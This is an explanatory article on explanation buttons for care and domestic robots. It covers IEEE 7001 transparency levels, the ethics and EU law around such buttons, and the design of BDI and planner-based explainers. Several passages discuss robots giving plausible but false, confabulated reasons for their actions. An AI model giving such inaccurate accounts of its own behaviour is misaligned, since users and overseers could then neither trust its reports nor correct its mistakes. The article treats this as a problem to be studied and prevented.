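# Explanation Buttons and Self-Explaining Behaviour in Care and Domestic Robots

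## What an explanation button is and where the idea came from

An explanation button is a control that makes a robot explain what it is doing or has just done. It can be a physical button, an icon on a screen or a spoken question. The proposals are for care robots, which help older or disabled people at home or in care facilities, and domestic robots such as vacuum cleaners. Both work close to people with no technical training.

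Suppose a care robot is laying out a woman's lunch. It sets down a plate, then leaves the room with the cutlery still on its tray. She presses a button on the handset beside her chair, and a voice answers, "My battery was low, so I went to charge. I will be back in twenty minutes." Knowing this, she can wait or fetch the cutlery herself, and she need not call anyone to report a broken robot. Whether the answer is true depends on how the engineers designed the system that produces it.

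### From a curtain to a button

The proposal grew out of a set of British rules for robotics that do not mention a button. In September 2010 two UK research councils, one for engineering and the physical sciences and one for the arts and humanities, brought together roboticists, lawyers, artists and social scientists. The group wrote five rules for people who design, sell and use robots, and put them online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) later published them formally in *Principles of robotics*. Rule four states that robots are manufactured artefacts, that designers should not make them deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that "their machine nature should be transparent".

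The group wrote the rule because it worried that when an owner had grown fond of a companion robot, the manufacturer could claim that the robot had needs or desires and charge the owner for meeting them. It wanted a guaranteed way to "lift the curtain", a phrase it took from *The Wizard of Oz*, and suggested visible bar-codes and a public register of what each robot does. It also admitted that this rule was the hardest of the five to express clearly. An owner could use these measures to learn what the robot is and perhaps what its makers built it for, but not why it has just done something, such as leave the room.

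That second kind of transparency appeared in 2016, in the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from an ethics initiative of the IEEE, an engineers' association. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol and one of the group behind the British rules, co-chaired the initiative's General Principles committee, as he recounted in Robohub's *Ethically aligned design*. The committee counted a system as transparent if people can discover how and why it made a decision or, for a robot, acted as it did. It said the means of providing transparency should vary with the audience, and mentioned the button in a parenthesis among its examples. Users of care or domestic robots would get a "why-did-you-do-that button" that makes the robot explain its latest action. Certifiers would get the algorithms and an account of how they were verified, and accident investigators would get a secure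 store of sensor and internal data, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

IEEE first labelled the passage about the button a "candidate recommendation" and warned that committee members might not have reached consensus on the content. In the later edition, IEEE dropped the word "candidate", moved the button to the top of a numbered list and barely changed the wording. In neither edition did IEEE include evidence alongside the recommendation that users would press such a button or benefit from it.

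Winfield then extended the idea from a button to a conversation with the robot. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), he defended what he called a "radical proposition", that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He argued that an elderly relative should be able to ask her care robot why it did something unexpected and get an intelligible reply, though she does not need to understand the robot as its repair engineer does. In *Why Did You Just Do That?*, the abstract of a plenary talk for an Aarhus University conference, he added a question about the future: "Robot, what would you do if I fell down?" He reasoned that the answers help the user build a mental model of how the robot works and what it will do next. Others have taken up the idea, including the German Aerospace Center with its Green Button Challenge.

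The reason given for the button changed between 2016 and 2021. In 2016 the IEEE committee held that transparency matters to users because it "builds trust in the system", and Winfield repeated the phrase in 2017. By 2021 he and his co-authors wanted transparency to help users calibrate their confidence as well as build it, and they listed over-confidence among the unsolved problems. The change matters because an honest account of a robot that often makes mistakes should lower its user's trust, so a button that works well could fail by the 2016 standard.

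### The standard's levels for end users

The 2016 recommendation was for standards with measurable, testable levels of transparency. IEEE set up a working group, P7001, chaired by Winfield, to develop one. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, and *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) presents the final text. IEEE approved the standard in December 2021, hence the name IEEE 7001-2021, and published it in March 2022. Compliance is voluntary, though manufacturers may have separate legal duties.

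The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be "honest", relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of detail meaningful to the person who receives it. Winfield and colleagues explain that "honest" excludes false or deceptive information. They treat explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts.

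The draft divides stakeholders into five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. The scale for a robot's end users, in the article's abbreviated wording, is as follows.

| Level | What the maker provides for end users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
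| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, which explains the robot's previous action in displayed or spoken text |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function |
| 5 | Not defined |

Unlike the investigators' levels, the users' levels do not build on one another. A maker may supply the level 2 simulation instead of the manual, or both, and by the same logic a robot could have the "why" function without a simulation. The drafting group deliberately set the upper levels above ordinary practice. In 2021 its members judged levels 3 and 4 to be beyond the state of the art in robotics, though methods were emerging.

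The draft and the published standard may differ at the top of the scale. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels in the published standard for each category of stakeholder, from minimally acceptable to stringent. This seems inconsistent with the undefined fifth level for users in the table, so it is safest to assume that the gap exists only in the draft. The two versions have the same purpose, and IEEE's statement of purpose for the published standard again uses a care robot as the example. If the robot behaves in a puzzling way, the people around it may lose confidence in it and use it less.

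The standard does not require every robot to have a button. A robot's makers are supposed to decide how much transparency it needs through an ethical risk assessment, a structured review of the harms it might do. In one worked example, Winfield and colleagues imagine a company that adapts its vacuum cleaner for hospitals and elder care homes. They ask for a manual and an online visual guide, but leave out levels 3 and 4 because the machine has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can signal. Their other example, a talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes, also stops at level 2.

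The word "honest" makes level 3 hard to assess. The draft's tests are yes-or-no checks that a property is demonstrably present. An assessor can press a button and hear an answer, but needs something to compare it with to judge whether it is honest. The natural candidate is an execution trace, a time-ordered record of what the robot perceived, decided and did. The draft asks for such records only on the accident investigators' scale, where level 3 covers the logging of high-level decisions and level 4 the reasons for them. A robot's levels for different groups are independent, so it could apparently reach level 3 for users while keeping no record of its reasons.

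### The terms, with household examples

The robot gave the woman at lunch an on-request explanation because she asked for one. If it had announced its low battery before turning to the door, the explanation would have been proactive. The IEEE scale for users rewards answers to questions. By contrast, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of software and machines that adjust their own behaviour, ranks systems on six levels, from 0 to 5, and includes unasked explanations from level 2. At that level, a system already detects when its behaviour needs explaining and offers an explanation. At level 5, it can explain all of its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant audience.

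A user who asks a robot "why?" may want to know different things. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, describe a user who asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The robot could answer with a cause (the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning) or a purpose (so that the user can have a cold drink when going out later). If the user asks a contrastive question, which names the alternative, such as "Why the pantry and not the refrigerator?", the robot can tell which part of its behaviour to explain. This helps because nobody could take in a complete account of everything the robot computed.

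An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the action, and plausible if it sounds right to the listener, whether or not it is faithful. In the lunch example, suppose the battery was nearly full and the robot left because its program mistook a cry for help on a television in the next room for a resident in distress. "My battery was low" is then plausible but false. "I heard someone call for help" is faithful, although nobody had called, because that mistake is what sent the robot out of the room. An explanation can be faithful even when the robot was wrong, and it is often most useful then because it shows the user or the engineer what to fix.

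The sentence about the battery was a confabulation if it came from a program that composes plausible reasons without consulting any record of what the robot did or computed. The listener may have no way to tell. Sakai and Nagai note a common belief that robots do not lie and that their knowledge is always correct, which would make a fluent wrong answer more dangerous from a robot than from a person. Members of the P7001 group disagreed over whether explanations are preferable to plain logs, since an explanation is the system's interpretation of events and can introduce errors that the log does not contain.

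Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, as a user's stated willingness to depend on a robot. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or overrides the robot's work. A man whose robot fetches his tablets may tick "strongly agree" beside "I trust this robot" and still read the label every time, in which case his trust is high but his reliance is guarded. If the robot almost never fails to bring a box but often confuses two boxes of the same colour, his trust is calibrated when it is high for the fetching and low for the choice of box. He then lets the robot fetch the tablets but reads the label himself. If he swallows whatever it brings without checking the label, that is over-trust, meaning trust or reliance greater than the robot's reliability warrants. We can therefore learn little from a rise in the questionnaire score after an explanation until we know how reliable the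 robot was.

How hard it is to produce a faithful explanation depends on how the robot's program chooses actions. In some robots, engineers write the options down in explicit form. The program of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) robot lists its beliefs (battery at 12 per cent), its aims (finish laying the table, stay charged) and the plan it has adopted (go to the charger, then return). "Beliefs" and "aims" are labels for entries in the program, and an explanation can quote those entries. In other robots, a neural network has learned from examples or from trial and error which movements to make. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, for instance, uses a very large number of numerical weights to turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. Its execution trace can show the images that went in and the movements that came out, but there may be no entry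 anywhere that gives a reason. Sakai and Nagai pointed to a version of this difficulty in robots that learn by reinforcement, that is, from a numerical reward. Without an explicit model of its surroundings, such a robot can explain only that an action should maximise its total reward, which would not help a woman who is waiting for her cutlery. Some robots combine the two, with an explicit plan that selects the task and a network that moves the arm. An explanation may then faithfully give the reason for the task but not for the way the arm grips an object.

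This leaves three questions, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether a robot should explain itself when its user asks. That depends on what its makers owe the user and on the loss of privacy, the demand on attention and the engineering work that an answer involves, so it requires argument as well as knowledge of what users want. The second is whether the explanation is true, which an engineer can find out only by comparing the robot's words with what its program did. The third is how the explanation affects trust, which requires observing the people who hear it and knowing how reliable the robot was. Answering one question does not settle the others. The woman at lunch, for example, may have every right to an explanation, receive a false one, and trust the robot more because of it.

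## Arguments and rules on whether a robot should explain itself

Roboticists and ethicists give four reasons why a robot should answer when users ask what it is doing. An answer helps them predict the robot, keep some control over their care, catch and contest its mistakes, and hold someone accountable. Each reason implies a different standard for a good answer, so an explanation button could meet one standard and fail the others.

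### The case for an answer on request

Winfield and colleagues argue that because a vulnerable person may feel very unsure about robots, a care robot must be predictable, must never frighten her and above all must be safe. To predict the robot's behaviour from an explanation, she has to generalise. If it tells her "My battery was low", she infers that it leaves whenever its battery runs low, and the next time it turns for the door during a meal, she stays in her chair instead of getting up to follow it. If it actually left because it heard a cry for help on a television, she has learned a false rule, and its next departure will surprise her as much as the last one did. The argument therefore supports only faithful explanations, preferably ones that name a cause that will recur.

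Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Robots and Transparency*, start from autonomy, the opportunity to deal with one's surroundings on one's own terms. They write mainly about robots that process personal data and borrow a demanding account of informed consent from medical ethics. Under this account, the user must be capable of consenting and free from coercion. She must also receive the relevant information in a form she can understand, have opportunities to understand it, and actively give permission. Ticking a box to accept terms and conditions fails this test, because the terms are often long and still vague about what she would most want to know.

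The same reasoning applies to a robot's actions as well as to data. Suppose a man agrees to a robot that reminds him to take his tablets, and three months later it phones his daughter because he has missed two doses. If he can ask the robot why, he learns what he has in effect agreed to and can ask someone to switch the calls off. That gives him control only if somebody acts on his objection. Felzmann and colleagues point out that in healthcare, management decides to deploy a robot, staff bring it into daily care, and relatives may decide whether a family member takes part. A resident could therefore have a working explanation button but no say in these decisions.

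An explanation also gives a user something to dispute. Suppose a robot refuses to give a woman a painkiller. If it says that its record shows a dose at noon, she can reply that she dropped that tablet down the sink, and a carer can check. Without the reason, she can only repeat her request. A plausible but false reason may be worse than none, because she would waste effort correcting a record that had nothing to do with the refusal.

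Felzmann and colleagues include this kind of challenge in a table, adapted from Weller, of what different parties want from transparency. The table lists deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, separately. A deployer may want an explanation to make users comfortable so that they keep using the system, or to lead them into some action, such as a purchase. While the robot is working well, the same answer can satisfy both the user and the deployer. When it makes a mistake, the user needs an answer that exposes the mistake, but the deployer has a commercial reason to prefer a soothing one. Someone other than the seller should therefore test whether the answers are faithful.

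The argument from accountability starts from the fact that people hold each other responsible partly by demanding answers. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) points out that many machines cannot answer, so the person affected has to ask a human associated with the system instead. The paper treats a direct exchange with the machine as a fuller kind of answerability, though it does not require machines to respond exactly as people would.

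In *Should Care Robots Answer?* (2026), Kropf, an ethicist at the University of Graz, applies the idea to care robots. Kropf divides answerability into a subjective part, the actor's reasons and justifications, and an objective part, how comprehensible and how morally good the explanation is. The distinction is useful when a robot says, "I left you on the floor because my battery was low." That explanation is comprehensible and may be faithful, but the reason is terrible, and whoever set the robot's priorities should be told. Kropf concludes that we can treat a care robot as answerable, and that the people it affects may have a right to demand explanations from it, although it is not accountable in the human sense. The weak point is sincerity, which Kropf grants current systems can approximate only minimally.

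It is less clear what follows once the robot has answered. The University of Graz's *Kropf, Spöck und Werner* (2026) reports that a related article by Kropf and two colleagues describes care robots as suitable addressees of "thin blame" without counting them as moral agents. But a robot cannot pay compensation or change the way its maker tests products, so if only the robot is blamed, nobody puts anything right. Its answer helps with accountability only when it points to a person, as in "The night manager set me to leave at ten per cent battery." After a serious accident even that would not be enough, and IEEE's draft standard provides investigators with logs instead of spoken answers. Accountability is therefore a better argument for keeping records than for fitting a button, unless the button draws on the records.

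### Objections and replies

An explanation may make people trust an unreliable robot. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model, and they connect this with automation bias, the tendency to assume that an automated system is accurate. Defenders of explanation reply that a good explanation helps people judge how much to trust the robot. If the robot answers, "I brought the blue box, but I could not read the label," the man who asked should read the label himself. This works only if the explanation gives the robot's actual reasons and the listener notices when a reason is weak. If the robot gives a fluent reason for every action, right or wrong, its explanations do not help him judge when to trust it.

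Felzmann and colleagues report the opposite worry, that transparency may backfire by lowering trust, which would be a drawback for developers with no clear benefit. A user has no reason to regret losing trust in an unreliable robot, but she loses out if an honest account of a minor fault discourages her from using a robot that would have helped her.

A robot that gives reasons for its actions may also encourage people to think it has a mind. Felzmann and colleagues note that people intuitively relate to robots as if they were living beings, and an answer that mentions the robot's wants and worries could strengthen this habit. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* concedes that machines which respond just as humans do may be more likely to deceive us. This is awkward for the button's supporters, because the idea grew out of a British rule that a robot's machine nature should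 be transparent. They can reply that the robot could word its answers differently. For example, "The schedule lists your tablets for nine o'clock" gives a reason without mentioning a desire, though such an answer may sound stiffer and be harder for some listeners to follow.

Felzmann and colleagues take from Fischer a related concern that an assistive robot might spoil natural, seamless interaction if it is too open about how it processes information. This objection is weaker, since a user has no chance to consent to being recorded if the conversation flows only because she does not realise that the robot is recording her.

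In a shared building, a truthful answer to one resident may reveal something private about another. If Mrs Ahmed asks why her tea was late, the true answer may be that the robot stopped to help Mr Cole, who had fallen in the bathroom. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their talking teddy bear, whose explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. Designers can shorten the answer to "I was helping someone else," which tells Mrs Ahmed less but does not deceive her. In a home with only three residents, even this may identify Mr Cole, so the robot can instead say, truthfully, that it cannot give the reason.

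Shorter answers do not remove every risk to privacy. To give fuller answers to the right people, the robot has to identify who is asking, perhaps by recognising faces or voices, and so it collects more personal data. The log of its reasons is also sensitive, because a care robot often acts in response to falls, missed tablets and trips to the lavatory, and the log will record them.

The people who most need a predictable robot may be the least able to use an explanation button. A woman with dementia has to notice that the robot did something odd, remember it long enough to ask, find the button and follow the reply. Felzmann and colleagues warn that transparency methods that work for other users may fail for vulnerable ones, and they wrote in 2019 that researchers still had to gather evidence about what would work. In the button's favour, it interrupts nobody who leaves it alone, and a carer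 or relative can press it for her. A carer can catch mistakes this way, but the carer's question does much less for the woman's own control and nothing for her fear at the moment when the robot turns towards her. She may be better off with a robot that moves slowly, keeps to a routine and announces itself in a few words. But dementia varies, and leaving the button out for everyone with a diagnosis would deny explanations to people who could use the button.

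Finally, a reliable and well-tested tool may not need to explain itself. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to any general principle that AI must be explicable, meaning that someone can explain its decisions. He argues that a particular decision needs explaining because of the harm it could do, whatever kind of system makes it. Many uses of AI carry little risk, and a blanket requirement would deprive us of their benefits. The "catch" concerns the decisions that do need explaining. An explanation helps us judge a decision only if we already know which considerations are acceptable. But if we know that, Robbins argues, we can write those considerations into an ordinary program and don't need a learned system whose reasons are hard to extract.

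This argument is persuasive for a robot that dispenses tablets, because the acceptable considerations are the prescription, the time and the last dose, and an engineer can program them directly. It is less persuasive for a robot that decides from camera images whether a woman on the floor has fallen or is stretching. A carer can see that "she was lying still and did not answer me" is a good reason to call for help and that "the rug was red" is a bad one, but nobody could write a complete set of rules for recognising a fall in an image. People can often judge a reason when they hear it without being able to list all the good ones in advance.

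This reply does not refute the simpler point about reliability, since most people use a lift without knowing how it chooses which floor to serve first. Buijsman (2026) takes the opposing view in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. In a teaching chapter on the earlier literature, Buijsman distinguishes whether trust in AI requires explanations from what other goals explanations might serve. A good record may be all a user needs to trust her robot, but she cannot learn from it why the robot rang her daughter or which of its actions was a mistake. Even a robot that gets 999 tasks in 1,000 right will make a mistake about every 25 days if it performs 40 tasks a day.

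### Which robots need a button

Winfield and colleagues exempt a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner from the "why" function because lights and sounds can signal its few behaviours. If we follow Robbins's advice and look at the decision instead of the machine, we find that one behaviour can have many causes. If the cleaner passes a patient's room without going in, the door may have been shut, the map may be out of date, a visitor's bag may have blocked the way, or a supervisor may have excluded the room. A light can show that the robot is cleaning or charging, but to show why it missed a room, the robot would need a separate signal for each cause, and staff would have to remember them all. On a ward where infections spread easily, a missed room could matter more than anything else the robot does.

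The imaginary company also plans a log for accident investigators, which will record the robot's high-level decisions but no personal data. The log will omit the reasons for those decisions because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn, so a supervisor with access to it might confirm that the robot skipped room 12 and still not know why. The company prepares by visiting healthcare facilities and talking to staff, managers and cleaning contractors. Winfield and colleagues mention no conversations with patients or residents, who presumably count as members of the public. The company provides the public with lights, sounds and published information about the robot's sensors and stored data.

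Winfield and colleagues see value in making a company justify each level of transparency it leaves out. The exemption may be right for a cleaner that only sweeps corridors and wrong for one that staff rely on to clean sickrooms. The number of behaviours a robot has is a poor guide to whether it should be exempt. An explanation button is worth having when users cannot tell which of several causes explains the robot's behaviour, and would act differently if they knew. The more harm a wrong guess could do, the stronger the case for a button. By this test, a robot that fetches medicines needs one, but a vacuum cleaner circling a chair leg does not. Huang and colleagues, whose engineering work Felzmann and colleagues review, similarly hold that users need to know what a robot would do only in critical states, where its choice of action matters.

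### What depends on evidence

Argument alone can settle part of this question. If a resident has a right not to be deceived about her care, a confabulated answer wrongs her even if it calms her and causes no accident, and a survey finding that residents are content would not change that. A robot's maker also remains responsible however well the robot words its answers. Most of the other claims rest on facts. Depending on how the facts in this table turn out, someone who accepts all the values behind the button could still reject it, and someone who shares the critics' values could accept it.

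| Argument or objection | What would have to be true in practice |
|---|---|
| Prediction and safety | People who hear explanations predict the robot better and fear it less |
| Control | Users ask for reasons, and someone changes the robot's behaviour when they object |
| Contesting mistakes | The explanations are faithful, and users recognise a bad reason |
| Accountability | The answer draws on a record and leads to a responsible person |
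| Over-trust | Explanations raise trust or reliance even when the robot is unreliable |
| A mind in the machine | Hearing reasons leads users to credit the robot with feelings or intentions it lacks |
| Privacy | Even short answers identify other residents |
| Dementia | Explanations confuse or distress people who cannot follow them |
| Reliability | Tests before sale predict how the robot will perform in a particular home |

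### What European law requires

The European Union has adopted something close to a duty to explain, though not the one that supporters of the button had in mind. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery and applies in general from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III lists mandatory health and safety requirements, including ergonomic principles meant to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. One principle covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately and to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why".

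The requirement covers planned actions, so it calls for a proactive explanation, such as "I am going to charge because my battery is low." A manufacturer could apparently comply without fitting a button or enabling the robot to answer questions about the past. The explanation is for operators, meaning people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The woman with the handset probably counts as an operator, but a resident who merely meets a robot in a corridor does not. Where the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the annex requires manufacturers to design the machine to come as close to it as possible.

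The regulation's definitions do not include the term "self-evolving", so it is uncertain which robots count. A robot that keeps learning in the home should qualify. A belief-desire-intention robot with a fixed set of plans may not, although its engineers could provide a faithful explanation much more easily than those of a learning robot. The regulation also leaves out household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's separate rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. That probably excludes an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, but not one built for hospitals.

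Annex III also requires manufacturers of self-evolving machines to make it possible to record data on how software-based safety systems reach safety-related decisions. The machine's control system must keep the data for a year. These records are only for showing a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine complies. A robot could therefore hold data that would help make its answers faithful, but the regulation gives its user no right to see that data.

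In July 2026 the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how these rules fit together with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It leaves the passage on planned actions unchanged but moves machinery into a group of products for which only a small part of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems. In exchange, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. These must provide a level of protection consistent with the Act and apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a commentary from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, concludes that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The requirements that the Commission must carry over include record-keeping, human oversight and information for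 the organisation that uses the system. They may lead to better logs in care robots, but none of them requires a robot to answer a resident's question.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system of a kind listed in the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that help public authorities decide who receives benefits or services. If a local authority used one to cut a woman's hours of home care, she could ask the authority why. The right does not cover her robot's everyday actions, such as turning left at the table or leaving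 with the cutlery, because no organisation has made a decision of this kind about her.

The two situations can overlap. Suppose the robot measures how fast she walks, and the authority's system uses the measurements to reduce her hours. Article 86 could then cover the decision about her hours, but still not the robot's movements. The rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so the right to an explanation will probably have little practical effect before then.

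Data protection law may be more useful to a resident who wants to know what information the robot has about her. As Felzmann and colleagues explain, the General Data Protection Regulation obliges whoever controls the robot's data to tell people, in plain language, what personal data is processed, for how long and why. It also gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and its preamble mentions an explanation of such decisions. For example, a care home would have to tell the woman at lunch that the robot stores her mealtimes, but she might still not find out why it left with her cutlery.

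## How a robot with an explicit plan answers "why did you do that?"

A robot can truthfully tell the woman at lunch why it left with her cutlery if its program stored the reason in a form another program can look up. Engineers have built explanation buttons on this basis for robots that follow explicit plans. One, from British and Dutch computer scientists, searches backwards through a record of what the program did. Another, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), looks ahead from the current action to the goal it serves.

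### Tracing an action back to a belief

In *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (2020), Koeman, Dennis and colleagues adapted a debugging tool to explain a robot's behaviour to its users. A programmer who sees a BDI robot do something odd needs to know what in the program led to it, and a user who presses an explanation button wants to know much the same thing. The researchers built their prototype for Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI systems.

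A plan in Gwendolen has a trigger event, a condition on the robot's beliefs and goals, and a list of steps. The lunch robot's charging plan might start when the belief "battery low" appears, require the charger to be free, and have the robot drive to the charger, charge and return. The program runs in a loop. On each pass, it picks one of its current tasks, which BDI programmers call intentions, finds the plans that fit, chooses one, carries out the next step and updates its beliefs from the sensors.

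The program adds an entry to the execution trace whenever it creates an intention, finds a plan's condition true, selects a plan or acts. The trace holds only these key events because storing the program's entire state at every step would slow it down. A tool can reconstruct the rest of the state from the trace.

When the user asks about an action, a function called "why" works back through the trace. In simplified form, it uses these rules:

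- why(action *a*) = the program had selected a plan that contains *a*, because why(that selection)
- why(selection of a plan) = the program believed the plan's condition, and the event that sets off the plan had occurred

In each case the function takes the most recent earlier entry that fits. If the woman asks why the robot left, it finds "drive to the charger" in the trace, goes back to the selection of the charging plan, and from there to "charger free" and "battery low".

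The robot may switch between several intentions, so the entry just before its departure may belong to a different one, such as laying the table. Each intention therefore has a number, and the function follows only entries with the same number. Otherwise the robot might give part of the lunch plan as its reason for leaving.

By default, Koeman and colleagues stop the function once it has given the reasons for selecting the plan and creating the intention, although it could continue back to when the robot was switched on. A user who wants more can click on part of the answer. In one of their test programs, which controls a robot that lifts rubble, the user can click on the robot's belief about its position to ask where that belief came from. Such questions end at "start", meaning the belief was there when the program began, or at "percept", meaning it came from the sensors. Koeman and colleagues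 also leave out the success of earlier steps in the plan, because they expect users would not count it as part of the reason.

At this point the explanation is still a chain of logical symbols. Koeman and colleagues turn it into English in a separate step, using a dictionary written for each application, which might turn "state(X)" into "the robot is in state X". This step can introduce errors. If an engineer translates "heard(help)" as "a resident needed help" instead of "I heard someone call for help", the sentence is false whenever the cry came from a television, even though the trace is correct. Anyone who tests the button has to check the dictionary, or any language model used in its place, as well as the trace.

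### Following a plan forward to its goal

Robots commonly have a red button for an emergency stop. DLR's Green Button Challenge called for a green one as well. Pressing it once makes the robot say what it is doing, and pressing it again makes it say why. *Explainability in Robotics* (Stulp, Bauer and colleagues) reports that the challenge began as a competition within one DLR institute, where five teams spent a week on robots for space, healthcare and assembly work. Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot designed to assist astronauts, won in January 2020. *Explainability and Knowledge Representation in Robotics* (Stulp, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes how its button works.

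Justin's program stores the preconditions and effects of each action the robot can perform. Preconditions must be true before the robot starts the action, and effects become true when it finishes. Given a goal, a planning program finds a sequence of actions whose effects achieve it. To say what it is doing, Justin reports the name of the current action. To say why, it uses the fact that an action belongs in the plan because one of its effects is either a precondition of a later action or part of the goal.

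Suppose a care robot plans to bring a resident a glass of water. It starts in the kitchen with its hand free, and its goal is "resident has water".

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the cupboard | Robot in kitchen; hand free | Cupboard open |
| 2 | Take out a glass | Robot in kitchen; hand free; cupboard open | Glass in hand; hand not free |
| 3 | Fill the glass | Robot in kitchen; glass in hand | Glass full |
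| 4 | Drive to the resident's chair | Robot in kitchen | Robot at chair; robot not in kitchen |
| 5 | Hand over the glass | Robot at chair; glass in hand; glass full | Resident has water; hand free |

The program draws its links backwards from the goal. For each thing that has to be true, it looks for the latest earlier action that makes it true:

- The goal needs "resident has water", which step 5 provides, so the program links step 5 to the goal.
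- Step 5 needs the robot at the chair (step 4), the glass full (step 3) and the glass in its hand (step 2), so the program links all three steps to step 5.
- Step 3 also needs the glass in the robot's hand, so the program links step 2 to step 3 as well.
- Step 2 needs the cupboard open, so the program links step 1 to step 2.
- The remaining preconditions, "robot in kitchen" and "hand free", were true at the start and get no links.

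Working backwards matters in longer plans. If the robot had to put the full glass down to open a door and then pick it up again, both pick-ups would produce "glass in hand". The hand-over depends on the second, which a backward search finds first.

Suppose the resident's daughter is in the kitchen and presses the button while the robot is opening the cupboard. If the robot follows one link per press, it gives these answers.

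| Press | Link followed | Spoken answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "I am opening the cupboard." |
| 2 | Step 1 to step 2 | "The cupboard has to be open so that I can take out a glass." |
| 3 | Step 2 to step 3 | "The glass has to be in my hand so that I can fill it." |
| 4 | Step 3 to step 5 | "The glass has to be full so that I can hand it over." |
| 5 | Step 5 to the goal | "I will hand it over so that the resident has water." |
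| 6 | None left | "I don't know. Nobody told me." |

The explanation never mentions the drive to the chair, because opening the cupboard does not make it possible. At the third press, the program could name either filling the glass or handing it over, since the robot must be holding the glass to do either. Stulp and colleagues follow the link from an action's first listed effect, which they take to be its main purpose. Here both links come from the same effect, so that rule does not determine which to follow. The example uses the nearer action, filling the glass. If it used the later one, the explanation would skip the filling and the daughter would reach the goal in fewer presses.

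The last answer comes from Justin. In DLR's demonstration, the robot was rotating a solar panel on a mock Martian solar farm. At the second press, it gave the whole chain of reasons at once, saying that the panel had to be aligned so that Justin could wipe it and it would be clean. At the next press, it said, "I don't know. Nobody told me." A care robot that answered this way would save the daughter several presses but give her more to take in at once.

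Justin's last answer is accurate, but it leaves out what the resident may most want to know, which is why the robot is bringing her water she did not ask for. Perhaps a nurse added the task to the schedule because of a heatwave. The planner receives the goal but does not choose it, so the plan contains no reason for it. If engineers stored who set each goal and why, the robot could answer, "The day nurse asked me to bring you water every two hours."

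In Sakai and Nagai's terms, Koeman's method gives the cause of an action, while Justin's button gives its purpose. A Gwendolen robot might say that it took a glass because it believed the resident's jug was empty. Justin would say that it took the glass to fill it. If the jug was full all along, only the Gwendolen robot's answer would reveal the mistake, because Justin's answers leave out its program's starting assumptions.

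### What the robot would do, and why it took one route

A robot needs more than a record of past events to answer a resident who asks what it would do if she fell down. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) proposes that the robot answer by simulating itself. He and his colleagues had already built such a simulation, called a consequence engine, into small robots. The engine uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to simulate and evaluate the result of each action the robot could take next. The robot's main program then uses these evaluations as guidance on which actions to take or avoid.

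In one experiment, a robot with the engine travelled down a corridor where five other robots, standing in for people, moved at random. The engine updated their positions every half second. The robot travelled slightly further than one that only reacted to obstacles, but the others never came within its safety radius.

To answer the resident's question, the robot would set up its model to match the situation she describes, run it, and put the predicted actions into words. To answer "why did you just do that?", it would re-run its latest actions from memory and might say, in Winfield's example, "I turned left because I didn't want to bump into you." Winfield presents this as a thought experiment. *Experiments in artificial culture* adds that the engine clears its short-term memory after each cycle, so the robot would need a longer memory of the simulations that led to its actions. Those simulations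 would contain its reasons for acting, such as a collision when it went straight on instead of turning left.

A robot's answer to a "what if" question can be no better than the simulation behind it. When Winfield and his colleagues had two robots with engines approach each other, each predicted that the other would go straight on. In one of five runs they turned into each other's path, as people sometimes do on a pavement, and had to work out how to pass. In another experiment, two robots headed for danger at the same time and a third had to choose which to rescue. In three of five trials the rescuer set off towards one and then switched to the other, partly because it reconsidered about once a second. Winfield calls this robot "pathologically indecisive". If a resident asked such a robot whom it would help first, a single confident answer would mislead her.

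A person may also ask why the robot took a particular route. The plan for the glass of water includes the step "drive to the resident's chair" but does not specify which way to go round the table. A separate program, the motion planner, looks for the path with the lowest cost that meets a set of constraints, such as not hitting anything. The cost is a score, and engineers decide what adds to it, such as fast movement.

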